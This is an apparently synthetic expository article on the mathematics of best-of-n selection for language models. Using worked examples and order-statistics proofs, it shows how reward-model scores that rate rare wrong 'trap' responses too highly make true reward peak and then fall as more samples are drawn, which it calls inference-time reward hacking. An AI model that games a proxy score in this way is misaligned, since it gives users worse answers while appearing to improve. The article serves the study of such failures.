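# When Drawing More Samples Lowers True Reward: The Order-Statistics Theory of Best-of-n Selection

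## What is best-of-n selection, and how can more draws make the result worse?

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. A program samples n responses to the same prompt, scores each one automatically and returns the one with the highest score. The method is also called reranking or rejection sampling. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second neural network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses a person would prefer.

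Best-of-n selection is popular because it is simple, needs no further training and lets the n draws run in parallel (Sriraman and Block, 2026, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*). A larger pool of draws is at least as likely to contain a good response, but the response selected from it can be worse. In two studies using school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as the pool grew. The fall came past 400 candidates in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at 512 candidates.

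### The setup

The fixed model that produces the responses is called the base policy. In reinforcement learning, where the term comes from, a policy is a rule for choosing actions; here it is a rule that turns a prompt into a probability distribution over responses. The n draws are independent, so each response comes from the same distribution regardless of the other draws.

Each response has two values. The true reward, R, measures the quality we want, such as correctness (1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one) or the degree of human approval. The proxy score, S, is a measurable substitute for R, usually the reward model's output. Best-of-n selection uses only S. The proxy error, ε, is S − R.

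Treating R as a number is somewhat idealised. Sriraman and Block point out that in dialogue or creative writing, people only report which of two responses they prefer, so nobody observes a numerical true reward. They therefore study the win rate, the chance that the selected response beats a fresh one from a comparison model. When answers are either right or wrong, win rate and expected true reward agree up to a constant factor, so these tasks are the simplest place to start.

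A single run of best-of-10 may return an excellent response or a useless one, so we study the expected result, which is the average over a great many runs. V(n) is the expected true reward of the response selected from a pool of n. V(1) is the expected true reward of one random draw, which is the base mean μ. If V(n) reaches its highest value at some finite n, that n is called the peak n.

Best-of-n selection depends only on each response's proxy rank, u, which is the share of the base policy's responses that score below it, from 0 to 1. Doubling every score or adding 5 to each therefore doesn't change which response is chosen. The calibration curve, Q(u), is the average true reward of responses at rank u. If the proxy orders responses well, Q(u) increases with u.

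Large pools push the choice towards the far right of that curve. With 69 draws, the winner has an even chance of coming from the top 1% of the base policy's responses by score. Best-of-n selection therefore depends mostly on how well the proxy works in its upper tail, the thin, high-scoring end of the distribution. Reward models are usually graded by averages over all responses, such as correlation, which measures from −1 to 1 how closely two quantities follow a straight line together. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, call this a blind spot, because a defect confined to the top percentile barely changes any average but can still determine which response a user receives.

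### An overrated winner is not yet a worse one

Discussions of best-of-n selection tend to use the term "winner's curse" for two different effects. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, introduced the term in 1971 to explain disappointing returns on oil drilling leases. Suppose a tract is worth the same to every bidder and each company's estimate is right on average. The company that bids highest has probably overestimated the tract's value. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, separated two versions: the winner may lose money outright, or the tract may merely be worth less than the winner's estimate. He also described classroom auctions of jars worth $8, in which the students' average estimate was $5.13 but the average winning bid was $10.01.

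Only the milder version carries over to best-of-n selection, because the proxy score is not a price that anyone pays. The score tends to overrate the response it selects. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved this for any choice of the option with the highest noisy estimate. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. The chosen option is therefore overrated by at least as much as the best option. If the estimates are unbiased, the best option is overrated by zero on average, so the chosen option is overrated by zero or more on average.

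In their simplest example, every option has a true value of zero, and each estimate adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of one. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the resulting disappointment, which is 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. The disappointment grows with every option added, but the winner's true value is always zero, so V(n) stays flat.

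Now suppose the responses differ in quality, and the score is S = R + ε, where the true reward R and the noise ε are independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of one. On average, half of any advantage in score is then real and half is noise. The winner among three responses has an average score 1.20 above the mean and an average true reward 0.60 above it. Among ten responses, these figures rise to 2.18 and 1.09. The winner's curse has nearly doubled, but so has the gain in true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derived the formula behind this result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. With this kind of noise, true reward falls short of what the proxy predicts but keeps rising with it. In their experiments, true reward eventually fell, so this kind of noise alone cannot explain their results.

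Correcting the winner's curse does not automatically prevent a decline in true reward. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy replaces each estimate with the value one should expect given that estimate and prior knowledge. Candidates from one base policy for one prompt all share the same prior, so the corrected score is the average true reward among responses with that raw score. If that average rises with the raw score, the correction preserves the ranking. The same response wins and V(n) does not change, although the winner is no longer overrated. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a simpler example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a positive constant. This proxy overrates every response but still selects the best candidate.

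A decline means that V(n) itself falls, which requires a higher score to go with a *lower* average true reward somewhere along the calibration curve. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses "winner's curse" for both the overrating and the decline, understandably, since optimistic errors lie behind both. Its formal definition of inference-time reward hacking covers only the decline, in which true reward drops past some threshold while the expected proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-n selection, that threshold is the n at which V(n) peaks.

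### A worked example with rare traps

Suppose that for some prompt the base policy produces three kinds of response.

| Kind | Share of draws | True reward R | Proxy score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Poor | 89.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Trap | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |

The proxy scores 999 in 1,000 responses exactly right. The remaining one is worthless but gets the highest possible score. It might be a wrong answer in a format that the reward model scores far too highly.

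Best-of-n selection returns a good response when the pool contains no trap and at least one good response. The chance of no trap in n independent draws is 0.999ⁿ. That includes the pools in which every response is poor, which have probability 0.899ⁿ. Subtracting gives

V(n) = 0.999ⁿ − 0.899ⁿ.

The winner's proxy score is 2 if the n draws include a trap, 1 if they include a good response but no trap, and 0 otherwise. Its average is therefore 2 − 0.999ⁿ − 0.899ⁿ.

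| n | Expected true reward V(n) | Expected proxy score | Overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.102 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.645 | 0.665 | 0.020 |
| 44 | 0.948 | 1.034 | 0.086 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 1.095 | 0.190 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 1.632 | 1.265 |

True reward peaks at n = 44 and then falls towards zero. From 2,302 draws on, the selected response is worse on average than a single random draw. The proxy score keeps rising towards 2, so anyone who watched only the score would see steady improvement. The proxy already slightly overrates the selected response at n = 10, where more draws still raise true reward substantially.

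The chance of success peaks at n = 44 because the 45th draw is slightly more likely to hurt than to help. A draw helps if all the earlier responses are poor and the new one is good, and it hurts if the current winner is good and the new response is a trap. At n = 44, the chance that all the responses are poor is 0.0092, so the 45th draw turns a failure into a success with probability 0.00092 and a success into a failure with probability 0.00095. Each later draw is even less likely to help, but its chance of hurting stays close to one in a thousand as long as the current winner is likely to be good.

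Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe the general pattern as a competition between right and wrong answers for the top score. A second draw helps if a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. In the trap example it does so 99.9% of the time, and the correlation between R and S is about 0.98, both of which would look excellent in an evaluation. But the result for very large pools depends on whether right or wrong answers have the higher extreme scores, and in this example only traps reach the highest scores.

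More draws can also lower true reward when rewards are not all-or-nothing. Wahi computed an exact example with five possible outputs whose true rewards run from 0 to 0.9. The proxy scores the three most common outputs roughly correctly, giving 0, 0.45 and 0.80 for true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 0.9. But it ranks two rare outputs above the best one. The first has a true reward of 0.4 and makes up 3.5% of the base policy's draws. The second, which the proxy ranks highest of all, has a true reward of 0.1 and makes up 0.5%. One random draw has an expected true reward of 0.31. Selection raises this to a peak of about 0.68, which Wahi's formula puts at eight draws. With more draws it falls toward 0.10, and at a hundred draws it is 0.29, already below the base mean. A second proxy in the same paper gives its highest score to the worst output, which makes up half of all draws. With that proxy, going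 from one draw to two cuts expected true reward from 0.31 to 0.18.

### What moves the peak, and what the model assumes

Making the traps in the trap example ten times rarer raises the correlation between proxy and true reward from 0.98 to 0.998. The peak in true reward moves only from 44 draws to 66, where its value is 0.99. The decline afterwards takes about ten times as many draws but still ends at zero, so in this example, at least, a higher correlation delays the loss of true reward without preventing it.

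Coverage is the probability that the base policy gives to good responses. When coverage falls, the peak comes later and is lower, even though the proxy judges each response as well as before. If traps stay at 0.1% and good responses fall from 10% to 1%, the peak moves to 239 draws because good responses take more draws to find. It reaches only 0.72 because a trap is more likely to have been drawn by then.

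The other influence is the tail of the proxy error, meaning how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount. The example shows little of this because its errors are only ever 0 or 2. Real scores vary continuously, and large errors may become rare quickly or slowly as their size increases. A Gaussian error has a light tail, so raising the threshold from two standard deviations to four cuts the probability of exceeding it by a factor of about 700. Under a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, a standard model of heavy tails, doubling the threshold cuts that probability only by a factor of four, however high the threshold already is. The largest errors in a pool of thousands will therefore be much larger in the Pareto case, even though most of the scores may look much alike.

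This analysis assumes that the base policy stays fixed and the draws are independent. If training updates the model between rounds, the mix of good responses and traps changes, and V(n) for the old mix no longer applies. If the model keeps repeating nearly the same response, a pool of 100 gives far fewer than 100 separate chances to draw a good response or a trap.

The calculation also concerns one prompt at a time. Sriraman and Block likewise fix the prompt and note that one can average over prompts at the end. This is mathematically valid, but the average can hide large differences between prompts. Suppose half of the prompts behave like the trap example and the other half have the same 10% of good responses but no traps. At n = 1,000 the average true reward is 0.68, but selection succeeds almost every time on the prompts without traps and just over a third of the time on the others.

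## How is the expected true reward at each n calculated?

The trap example had only three kinds of response, so listing the cases was enough to calculate V(n). Real proxy scores vary continuously, and a language model can produce far too many responses to list. The calculation is still short because, for a given n, the selected response's proxy rank has the same distribution for every prompt, base policy and proxy.

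### The winner's rank and the formula for V(n)

By the definition of proxy rank, a single random draw ranks below 0.9 with probability 0.9, and below any other value u with probability u. Its rank is therefore uniform between 0 and 1 if no two responses tie.

With n independent draws, the winner ranks below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. The density of the winner's rank is the derivative of uⁿ, which is n·uⁿ⁻¹.

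A winner at rank u has an expected true reward of Q(u). The losing responses don't affect this, because they are independent draws and their lower scores carry no information about the winner beyond its rank. Averaging Q over the winner's possible ranks gives

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

At n = 1 the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ is 1 everywhere, so V(1) is the average of Q, which is the base mean μ. At n = 2 the weight is 2u, which rises from 0 for the lowest-ranked response to 2 for the highest. At n = 64 the top response has a weight of 64, while a response of median rank has a weight of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ and is almost never selected. Gui and colleagues treat the formula as standard and credit Khalaf and colleagues with the version for language models.

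The derivation assumed no ties, but ties are very common in the trap example. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, handle them by giving each response a stretch of the rank scale as long as its probability. Sampling from the base policy is then equivalent to drawing a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and returning the response whose stretch contains it. Best-of-n selection draws n such numbers and keeps the largest, so a response whose stretch runs from a to b is selected with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. In the trap example, the poor responses fill the scale up to 0.899, the good ones run from there to 0.999, and the traps fill the rest. A good response is therefore selected with probability 0.999ⁿ − 0.899ⁿ, which matches the earlier result.

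For a smooth example, let Q(u) = uᵏ. The integral gives V(n) = n/(n + k), and the base mean is 1/(1 + k). A larger k confines the good responses to a narrower band at the top. With k = 9, the base mean is 0.1, as in the trap example, but V(n) always increases with n, reaching 0.5 at 9 draws, 0.88 at 64 and 0.99 at 1,000.

### What the formula leaves out

For a given n, V(n) depends only on which true rewards go with which proxy-score ranks. Rescaling the scores without changing their order can therefore change the size of the winner's curse but not V(n). A histogram of raw scores isn't enough to determine V(n), because every tie-free proxy has the same flat histogram once its scores are converted to ranks.

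Scatter around the calibration curve doesn't affect V(n) either. Suppose that Q(0.99) = 0.6. Every response at that rank might have a true reward of 0.6, or 60% of them might have a true reward of 1 and the rest 0. V(n) is the same in both cases, although the result of a single run is much less predictable in the second.

We can average over prompts before or after computing the integral. Gui and colleagues show that one can rank responses within each prompt, average the calibration curves across prompts, and use the averaged curve in the same formula.

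### An older theory of selecting by one score and receiving another

Statisticians worked out this calculation decades before anyone applied it to language models. They sorted pairs of measurements (X, Y) by X and called the Y paired with the r-th smallest X its "concomitant". If X is the proxy score and Y is the true reward, V(n) is the expected concomitant of the largest of n scores.

Herbert A. David named concomitants and was the first to study them as a class, according to his own report (David (1978), in *Order Statistics and Nonparametric Statistics*). Scaria (2003), in *Concomitants of Order Statistics from Morgenstern Family*, traces the idea to a paper David published in 1973. Bhattacharya (1974), in *Convergence of Sample Paths of Normalized Sums of Induced Order Statistics*, developed it at almost the same time under the name "induced order statistics", and both names are still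 in use.

The early applications resemble best-of-n selection. David's report describes using a cheap measurement on many items to choose the few that get an expensive one. It also covers predicting how a candidate who ranks r-th on one test will rank on a later one. In Scaria's example, a breeder selects rams by their genetic make-up but cares about the wool of their offspring. Best-of-n selection is the extreme case in which the breeder keeps only one ram.

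David's 1973 paper, as Scaria summarises it, covered the Gaussian case, where Y is a linear function of X plus independent noise. The winner's expected Y exceeds the mean of Y by the correlation between X and Y, times the standard deviation of Y, times the expected maximum of n standard Gaussian draws. In the earlier example with Gaussian R and ε, the correlation between S and R is 0.71 and the expected maximum of ten standard Gaussian draws is 1.54, so the gain is 0.71 × 1.54 = 1.09.

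Yang (1977) removed the Gaussian assumption in *General Distribution Theory of the Concomitants of Order Statistics*. For any joint distribution with a continuous X, the expected concomitant is the average of E[Y | X = x] over the distribution of the corresponding order statistic of X. For the largest X, this is the formula for V(n), written in raw scores instead of ranks.

Yang also derived the variance of the winner's true reward, which is the variance of Q(u) as the winner's rank varies plus the average scatter at that rank. Drawing more samples tends to shrink the first part but does not necessarily change the second. According to Scaria, David and Galambos showed in 1974 that for large Gaussian samples, the variance of a concomitant around its expected value depends only on the spread of Y and the correlation. In the example with R and ε, extra draws raise the winner's average true reward,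 but that reward still has a standard deviation of about 0.71 however large the pool becomes.

The same averaging gives the full distribution of the selected response's true reward. In *Stochastic Comparisons and Dependence among Concomitants of Order Statistics*, Khaledi and Kochar (2000) write the density of a concomitant as an average of the conditional densities of Y given X. Replacing Q(u) in the integral with the share of responses at rank u that are harmful, for example, gives the probability that the selected response is harmful.

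### What one more draw adds

After n responses, drawing another changes the result only if the new response outscores the current winner. If it does, the expected true reward changes by Q at the new rank minus Q at the old rank, which equals the sum of all the rises and falls in Q between the two ranks.

A rise or fall at rank u therefore counts only when the old winner ranks below u and the new draw ranks above it. The old winner is below u with probability uⁿ, and the new draw is above it with probability 1 − u. Adding up over all ranks gives

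V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u),

where dQ(u) is the change in Q at rank u. Where Q is smooth, this is its slope times a small step du, and where Q jumps, it is the size of the jump. An extra draw can lower V(n) only if Q falls somewhere.

In the trap example, Q jumps from 0 to 1 at rank 0.899 and back to 0 at rank 0.999, so the gain from one more draw is 0.101 × 0.899ⁿ − 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ. This gain first becomes negative at n = 44, the peak found earlier. If a trap replaces a poor response as the winner, the two jumps cancel because both responses have a true reward of 0.

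The literature on concomitants has another way to calculate the same gain. Take a pool of n and delete one response at random. With probability 1/n the deleted response is the winner, and the runner-up replaces it. Otherwise nothing changes. It follows that

V(n) − V(n−1) = (expected true reward of the winner − expected true reward of the runner-up) / n.

This is a special case of a recurrence that Scaria attributes to Jha and Hossein (1986). Anyone already running best-of-32 can easily check whether the 32nd draw helps by comparing the true rewards of the top two responses over many prompts. If the runner-up is better on average, the 32nd draw lowers the expected true reward.

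The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n+1), so the next draw's value depends mainly on how Q behaves near rank 1 − 1/n. For a smooth Q, Gui and colleagues show that the gain is exactly an average of the slope of Q, taken over a band about 1/n wide near that rank, divided by (n+1)(n+2). Because this divisor grows roughly as n², returns diminish quickly even when Q rises steadily. For example, if Q(u) = u, the 11th draw adds 1/132.

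V(n) itself also depends increasingly on the top of the curve:

| n | Winner's average rank | Winner's median rank | Weight above the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.841 | 3.9% |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.958 | 14.9% |
| 64 | 0.985 | 0.989 | 47.4% |
| 256 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 92.4% |

Gui and colleagues bound how much a defect in the top ranks can change V(n). If two calibration curves differ only in the top fraction δ of ranks, and true reward runs from 0 to 1, their V(n) values differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, the chance that the winner comes from that fraction. A defect in the top 0.1% can therefore shift V(16) by at most 0.016, which is too small for a modest experiment to detect, but it can shift V(1,000) by as much as 0.63.

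### Estimating the whole curve from one pool

One pool of K scored responses per prompt is enough to estimate V(n) for every n up to K. Running best-of-n many times for each n would waste most of the samples.

Sort the K responses from the lowest score to the highest and let rⱼ be the true reward of the j-th. Then imagine choosing n of the K at random, without replacement, and keeping the one with the highest score. The j-th response wins if the choice includes it and the other n − 1 all come from the j − 1 responses below it. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is

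V̂(n) = Σⱼ rⱼ · C(j−1, n−1) / C(K, n), with j running from n to K.

The formula averages over every possible subset, so it doesn't require simulating the selection. If several responses have the same score, the formula uses the tied group's average true reward for each of them.

Suppose a pool of four responses has true rewards 0, 0, 1 and 0, ordered from lowest to highest proxy score, so the top-scoring response is wrong and the second-highest is correct. For n = 1, the estimate is 1/4. For n = 2, the correct response has the higher score in two of the six possible pairs, so the estimate is 1/3. For n = 3, it has the highest score in one of the four triples, which gives 1/4 again, and for n = 4 it is never selected, which gives 0. A single pool is not enough to draw conclusions from, but averaging the same calculation over hundreds of prompts gives a usable curve.

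The estimate is unbiased because any n responses from an independent pool are themselves an independent sample of size n. It is noisiest when n is close to K. At n = K there is only one subset, so each prompt contributes only the true reward of its top-scoring response. Estimates at neighbouring values of n share nearly all their data, so the curve can look smooth even when the estimates are imprecise.

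Gui and colleagues prove that the marginal formula also has an exact counterpart here, in which the differences between successive rⱼ replace dQ. The main difficulty is labelling, because the estimate needs the true reward of all K responses, not only the winners. Labelling is easy for mathematics problems with known answers but expensive when people have to judge quality.

### How far selection moves the output distribution

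The weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of a response at rank u. The usual measure of how far best-of-n selection departs from the base policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the natural logarithm of this factor over selected responses. It is zero when selection changes nothing.

The logarithm of the factor is log n + (n − 1) log u. Over the winner's rank, log u averages −1/n, so the KL divergence comes out as

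log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 0.64 at n = 4, 3.17 at n = 64 and 5.91 at n = 1,000. It doesn't depend on the quality of the proxy. If the score were computed from the letters of the response and unrelated to its quality, Q would be flat and V(n) would stay at μ, but selection would still move the output distribution just as far.

Many papers quote this expression as the exact KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues list six, including the overoptimisation study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, and prove that the expression is only an upper bound. The calculation treats every rank as a different response. When one response covers a range of ranks, selection favours the top of that range over the bottom, but both are the same text, so this part of the shift doesn't add to the KL divergence. Ties between different responses also make the divergence smaller than the expression if the program breaks them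 at random.

Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n selection returns the worse output with probability 1/2ⁿ, so for large n it almost always returns the better one. Because the better output originally had probability 1/2, the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. The formula gives 1.40 at n = 10 and 3.62 at n = 100, and its value keeps growing with n.

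For n above 1, the formula equals the KL divergence only if scores are continuous and never tie, which is impossible with a finite set of possible outputs. The difference is negligible for long responses. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ. With n = 64 and δ of one in a million, the formula gives 3.17 and overstates the divergence by at most 0.008.

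The formula can be inaccurate for short factual answers. In a test on four hand-picked prompts with Google's Gemma 9B model, it was already well off at about 20 draws for questions like the capital of France. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that also uses the base policy's probability of the selected response, and it followed the true value closely in their examples. The correction favours best-of-n selection because published plots of win rate against KL divergence often rely on the formula, which can overstate how far the method moves from the base policy.

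## When does true reward keep rising with n, and when does it peak or fall?

An extra draw changes V(n) by the sum of the rises and falls in Q, each weighted by uⁿ(1 − u). These weights are positive and shift towards the top ranks as n grows. From these two facts, Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) switches between rising and falling no more times than Q(u) does. The result holds whatever makes Q fall, whether heavy-tailed proxy errors or something else.

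### Where V(n) ends up

As n grows, the winner's rank approaches 1, so V(n) approaches Q(1), the value of Q at the top of the ranking.

V(n) approaches Q(1) as n grows. If V(n) exceeds Q(1) at some n, it must later fall back towards Q(1), so only finitely many pool sizes can reach the maximum, and one of them is best. If V(n) is below Q(1) at every n, no finite n is best, because a large enough pool will beat any given one. If Q(1) is below the base mean μ, a large enough pool does worse than a single random draw.

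Q(1) can be irrelevant in practice because a realistic pool may never reach the ranks it describes. In the trap example, if only one response in a billion were a trap, Q(1) would still be 0, but it would take about a hundred million draws to lose a tenth of the achievable true reward. At ordinary pool sizes, the shape of V(n) depends on the rest of the Q curve.

### One peak in Q gives at most one peak in V

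As the gain formula already showed, V(n) never falls if Q never falls. Likewise, it never rises if Q never rises.

Now suppose that Q rises up to some rank p and falls after it. Dividing the gain from one more draw by pⁿ, which is positive and so leaves the sign alone, gives

[V(n+1) − V(n)] / pⁿ = ∫₀ᵖ (u/p)ⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u) − ∫ₚ¹ (u/p)ⁿ(1 − u) |dQ(u)|.

The first integral covers the ranks up to p, where Q rises. Since u/p is at most 1 there, the integral cannot increase with n. The second covers the ranks above p, where Q falls and u/p is above 1, so it cannot decrease with n. The first integral minus the second therefore never increases with n, and once it is zero or negative, it stays so.

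So once an extra draw stops raising V(n), no later draw raises it either. V(n) therefore has a single peak, and anyone increasing n one step at a time can stop at the first step that brings no gain. If Q falls strictly up to the top rank, the second integral grows without limit and V(n) peaks at a finite n.

In the trap example, setting the gain from one more draw to zero gives the peak for any share g of good responses and any share t of traps. The peak n is the first whole number at or above

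ln((g + t)/t) / ln((1 − t)/(1 − t − g)).

The trap share affects the location of the peak almost entirely through the logarithm in the formula's numerator. When good responses make up 10%, each tenfold reduction in the trap share therefore moves the peak later by about 22 draws, which is why it moved only from 44 to 66 when traps became ten times rarer.

V(n) may never rise even if Q has a single peak. If the average at n = 1 already puts more weight on the falling part of Q than on the rising part, V(n) falls from the first extra draw. Gui and colleagues found both patterns among reward models that scored 32 candidate programs per task on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs peaked at 2 draws and was 0.059 lower by 32. With Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, every pool larger than one did worse than a random draw,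 and the losses ranged from 0.076 to 0.171.

### Curves with several turns

The argument for a single peak extends to any number of turns. It is easiest to follow if Q changes only by jumps, say d₁ at rank u₁, d₂ at a higher rank u₂, and so on. The gain from one more draw is then a sum of terms of the form

dⱼ(1 − uⱼ) · uⱼⁿ.

Q has a turning point wherever its jumps, taken from the bottom rank to the top, switch between upward and downward. We want to show that the gain changes sign no more often than the jumps do.

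1. Let n take fractional values as well. The gain is then a smooth function of n, which has to pass through zero whenever it changes sign, so it is enough to count its zeros.
2. If all the jumps go the same way, every term has the same sign and the gain is never zero.
3. Otherwise, pick a rank c that separates the topmost run of same-direction jumps from the run just below it, and divide the gain by cⁿ. This leaves the zeros where they were.
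4. Take the slope of the result with respect to n. This multiplies each term by ln(uⱼ/c), which is positive above c and negative below it. The topmost run keeps its sign and everything below it flips, so the top two runs now agree and there is one switch fewer.
5. By Rolle's theorem, a smooth function has a point of zero slope between any two of its zeros. The gain therefore has at most one more zero than the function that step 4 produced.

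Repeating steps 3 to 5 removes the switches one at a time until step 2 applies. If Q has k turning points, the gain has at most k zeros and V(n) has at most k turns. For a smooth Q, the steps are the same, with integrals in place of the sums.

Gui and colleagues point out that this is essentially Laguerre's proof of Descartes' rule of signs, which limits the number of positive roots of a polynomial to the number of sign changes in its coefficients. They also give a shorter route through a general theory that Samuel Karlin set out in his 1968 book *Total Positivity*. A weighting K(n, u) is totally positive if every determinant built from it, with the n values and the u values both in increasing order, is at least zero. The two-by-two case requires that for n₁ < n₂ and u₁ < u₂,

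K(n₁, u₁) · K(n₂, u₂) ≥ K(n₁, u₂) · K(n₂, u₁).

In other words, a larger n must shift relative weight towards higher ranks. For uⁿ(1 − u), the left side is larger by a factor of (u₂/u₁) raised to the power n₂ − n₁, so the condition holds, and the larger determinants are positive too. By Karlin's variation-diminishing theorem, averaging a fixed function of u with totally positive weights cannot produce more sign changes in n than the function has in u. Here the function is the slope of Q, which changes sign where Q switches between rising and falling.

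If V(n) changes direction as many times as Q, its rises and falls come in the same order as Q's. Once n is large enough, V(n) rises if Q rises at the top of the ranking and falls if Q falls there.

The limit works in only one direction, because Q can turn without V(n) turning. Suppose the lowest-ranked 10% of responses have a true reward of 0.2, the next 10% have 0 and the remaining 80% have 1. Q falls and then rises, but V(n) always rises with n, going from 0.82 at one draw to 0.96 at two, because the winner rarely comes from the low ranks where Q dips.

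The result also holds exactly for the estimate V̂(n) from a single labelled pool. If V̂(n) rises and then falls, the average true rewards in that pool, listed in order of proxy score, must rise and fall somewhere, no matter how small or noisy the pool is. In the earlier four-response pool, the single peak in the estimates matched the single peak in the list. A turn in the list doesn't establish that the base policy's calibration curve turns, since sampling noise can easily add turns to a short list.

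### Four shapes, and a claim that there are no others

Khalaf and colleagues describe four shapes for the true-reward curve, and link each to the slope of Q at the lowest and highest ranks:

| Shape of V(n) | Their name | Slope of Q at the lowest rank | Slope of Q at the highest rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | Monotonic improvement | Up or flat | Up or flat |
| Rises, then falls | Reward hacking | Up | Down |
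| Falls, then rises | Reward grokking | Down | Up |
| Falls from the start | Immediate decline | Down or flat | Down or flat |

The third shape is the least familiar. A reward model might produce it by preferring long wrong answers to short passable ones while still giving its very highest scores to rare excellent ones. Suppose the bottom 60% of responses by score have a true reward of 0.5, the next 39% have 0 and the top 1% have 1. Then

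V(n) = 0.5 × 0.6ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

True reward falls from 0.31 at one draw to 0.08 at six, then passes 0.31 again at 37 draws and reaches 0.63 at 100. Someone who tested only small pools would conclude that selection is harmful. The single-peak proof, with its signs reversed, also covers this case, where Q falls and then rises. Once an extra draw raises true reward, every later one does too.

All four shapes do occur. But Khalaf and colleagues also claim that they are the only possible ones, because any bounded true reward gives V(n) at most one turning point. This claim is false. Take the calibration curve

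Q(u) = 30u − 54u² + 28u³.

It rises until rank 0.41, falls until rank 0.88 and then rises again to the top. Its values lie between 0 and about 5.2, and dividing by 6 would fit them between 0 and 1 without changing the shape. Since a term uᵏ contributes n/(n + k),

V(n) = 30n/(n + 1) − 54n/(n + 2) + 28n/(n + 3).

| n | V(n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 4.20 |
| 3 | 4.10 |
| 4 | 4.00 |
| 12 | 3.81 |
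| 100 | 3.95 |
| Limit | 4.00 |

V(n) peaks at 2 draws, falls to its lowest point at 12, and then climbs back towards 4. V and Q each have two turning points, which is consistent with the result of Gui and colleagues.

The error in the proof is subtle. Khalaf and colleagues treat n as continuous and write the slope of V(n) as

V′(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1/n + ln u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The factor 1/n + ln u is negative at low ranks and positive at high ones. The paper shifts the true reward to make it nonnegative, so the product Q(u)(1/n + ln u) also changes sign just once as u increases. Because the weights n·uⁿ⁻¹ are totally positive, the paper then applies Karlin's theorem to conclude that V′(n) changes sign at most once as n increases.

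But Karlin's theorem requires a fixed function, and this product changes with n. The rank at which it switches sign is e^(−1/n), which is 0.37 at n = 1 and 0.90 at n = 10. If we froze the product at its n = 10 form and averaged it with the weights for each n, the theorem would correctly limit that series of averages to one sign change. V′(n) takes only one value from each such series, so the limit doesn't carry over to it. Gui and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the theorem to the rises and falls of Q, which don't depend on n.

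The faulty step also leads to a false conclusion. Karlin's theorem preserves the order of signs, and the product always goes from negative to positive. If the step were valid, V′(n) could switch only from negative to positive, so V(n) could never rise and then fall. That would rule out reward hacking, which the theorem is supposed to explain, and contradict the trap example.

No correction seems to have followed. Khalaf and colleagues still stated in their NeurIPS 2025 slides that expected true reward has "at most one extremum", and they used this to justify searching for the best n by finding where the marginal gain is zero. In the cubic example, the marginal gain is zero near n = 2 and again near n = 12, and the second is the worst pool size.

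A weaker version of the claim is true. If Q has at most one turning point, so does V(n), and one of the four shapes must apply. This probably covers many practical cases, including a proxy that ranks most responses sensibly but gives some bad ones very high scores. The result depends on the shape of Q, not on boundedness, and that shape has to be measured or argued for.

### What the slopes at the two ends settle

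The slopes in the table are also an unreliable guide to the shape. In the cubic example, the actual curve has a peak and a trough, even though the slopes of Q at its two ends, 30 and 6, suggest steady improvement.

The prediction can also fail when Q has only one turn. For example, Q(u) = u(1 − u)² rises from the lowest rank to a peak at rank 1/3, then falls all the way to the top. For this Q, V(n) drops immediately, from 0.083 at one draw to 0.067 at two and 0.050 at three, rather than rising first as predicted.

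This curve is a borderline case because it flattens out at rank 1, where its slope is exactly zero. A triangular Q avoids this by rising linearly from 0 to 1 over the bottom tenth of ranks, then falling linearly to 0 at the top. Its slope is positive at the lowest rank and negative at the highest, yet V(n) still drops from 0.50 to 0.37 with the second draw.

V(n) eventually rises with n if Q slopes upwards at rank 1, and eventually falls if Q slopes downwards there. At n = 1 the response is equally likely to come from any rank, so the effect of the second draw depends on the whole curve, not just its slope at the bottom. This effect weights the slope of Q at each rank u by u(1 − u), which is largest at the median rank and zero at the lowest. In the triangle, Q rises only where this weight is small and falls across the range where it is large.

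### Mixing easy and hard prompts

The shape result holds whether the calibration curve is for one prompt or an average over many, but an average curve can have more turns than any of the curves that went into it. Gui and colleagues give the example of averaging easy prompts, whose curves peak at low ranks, with hard prompts, whose curves peak at ranks near the top.

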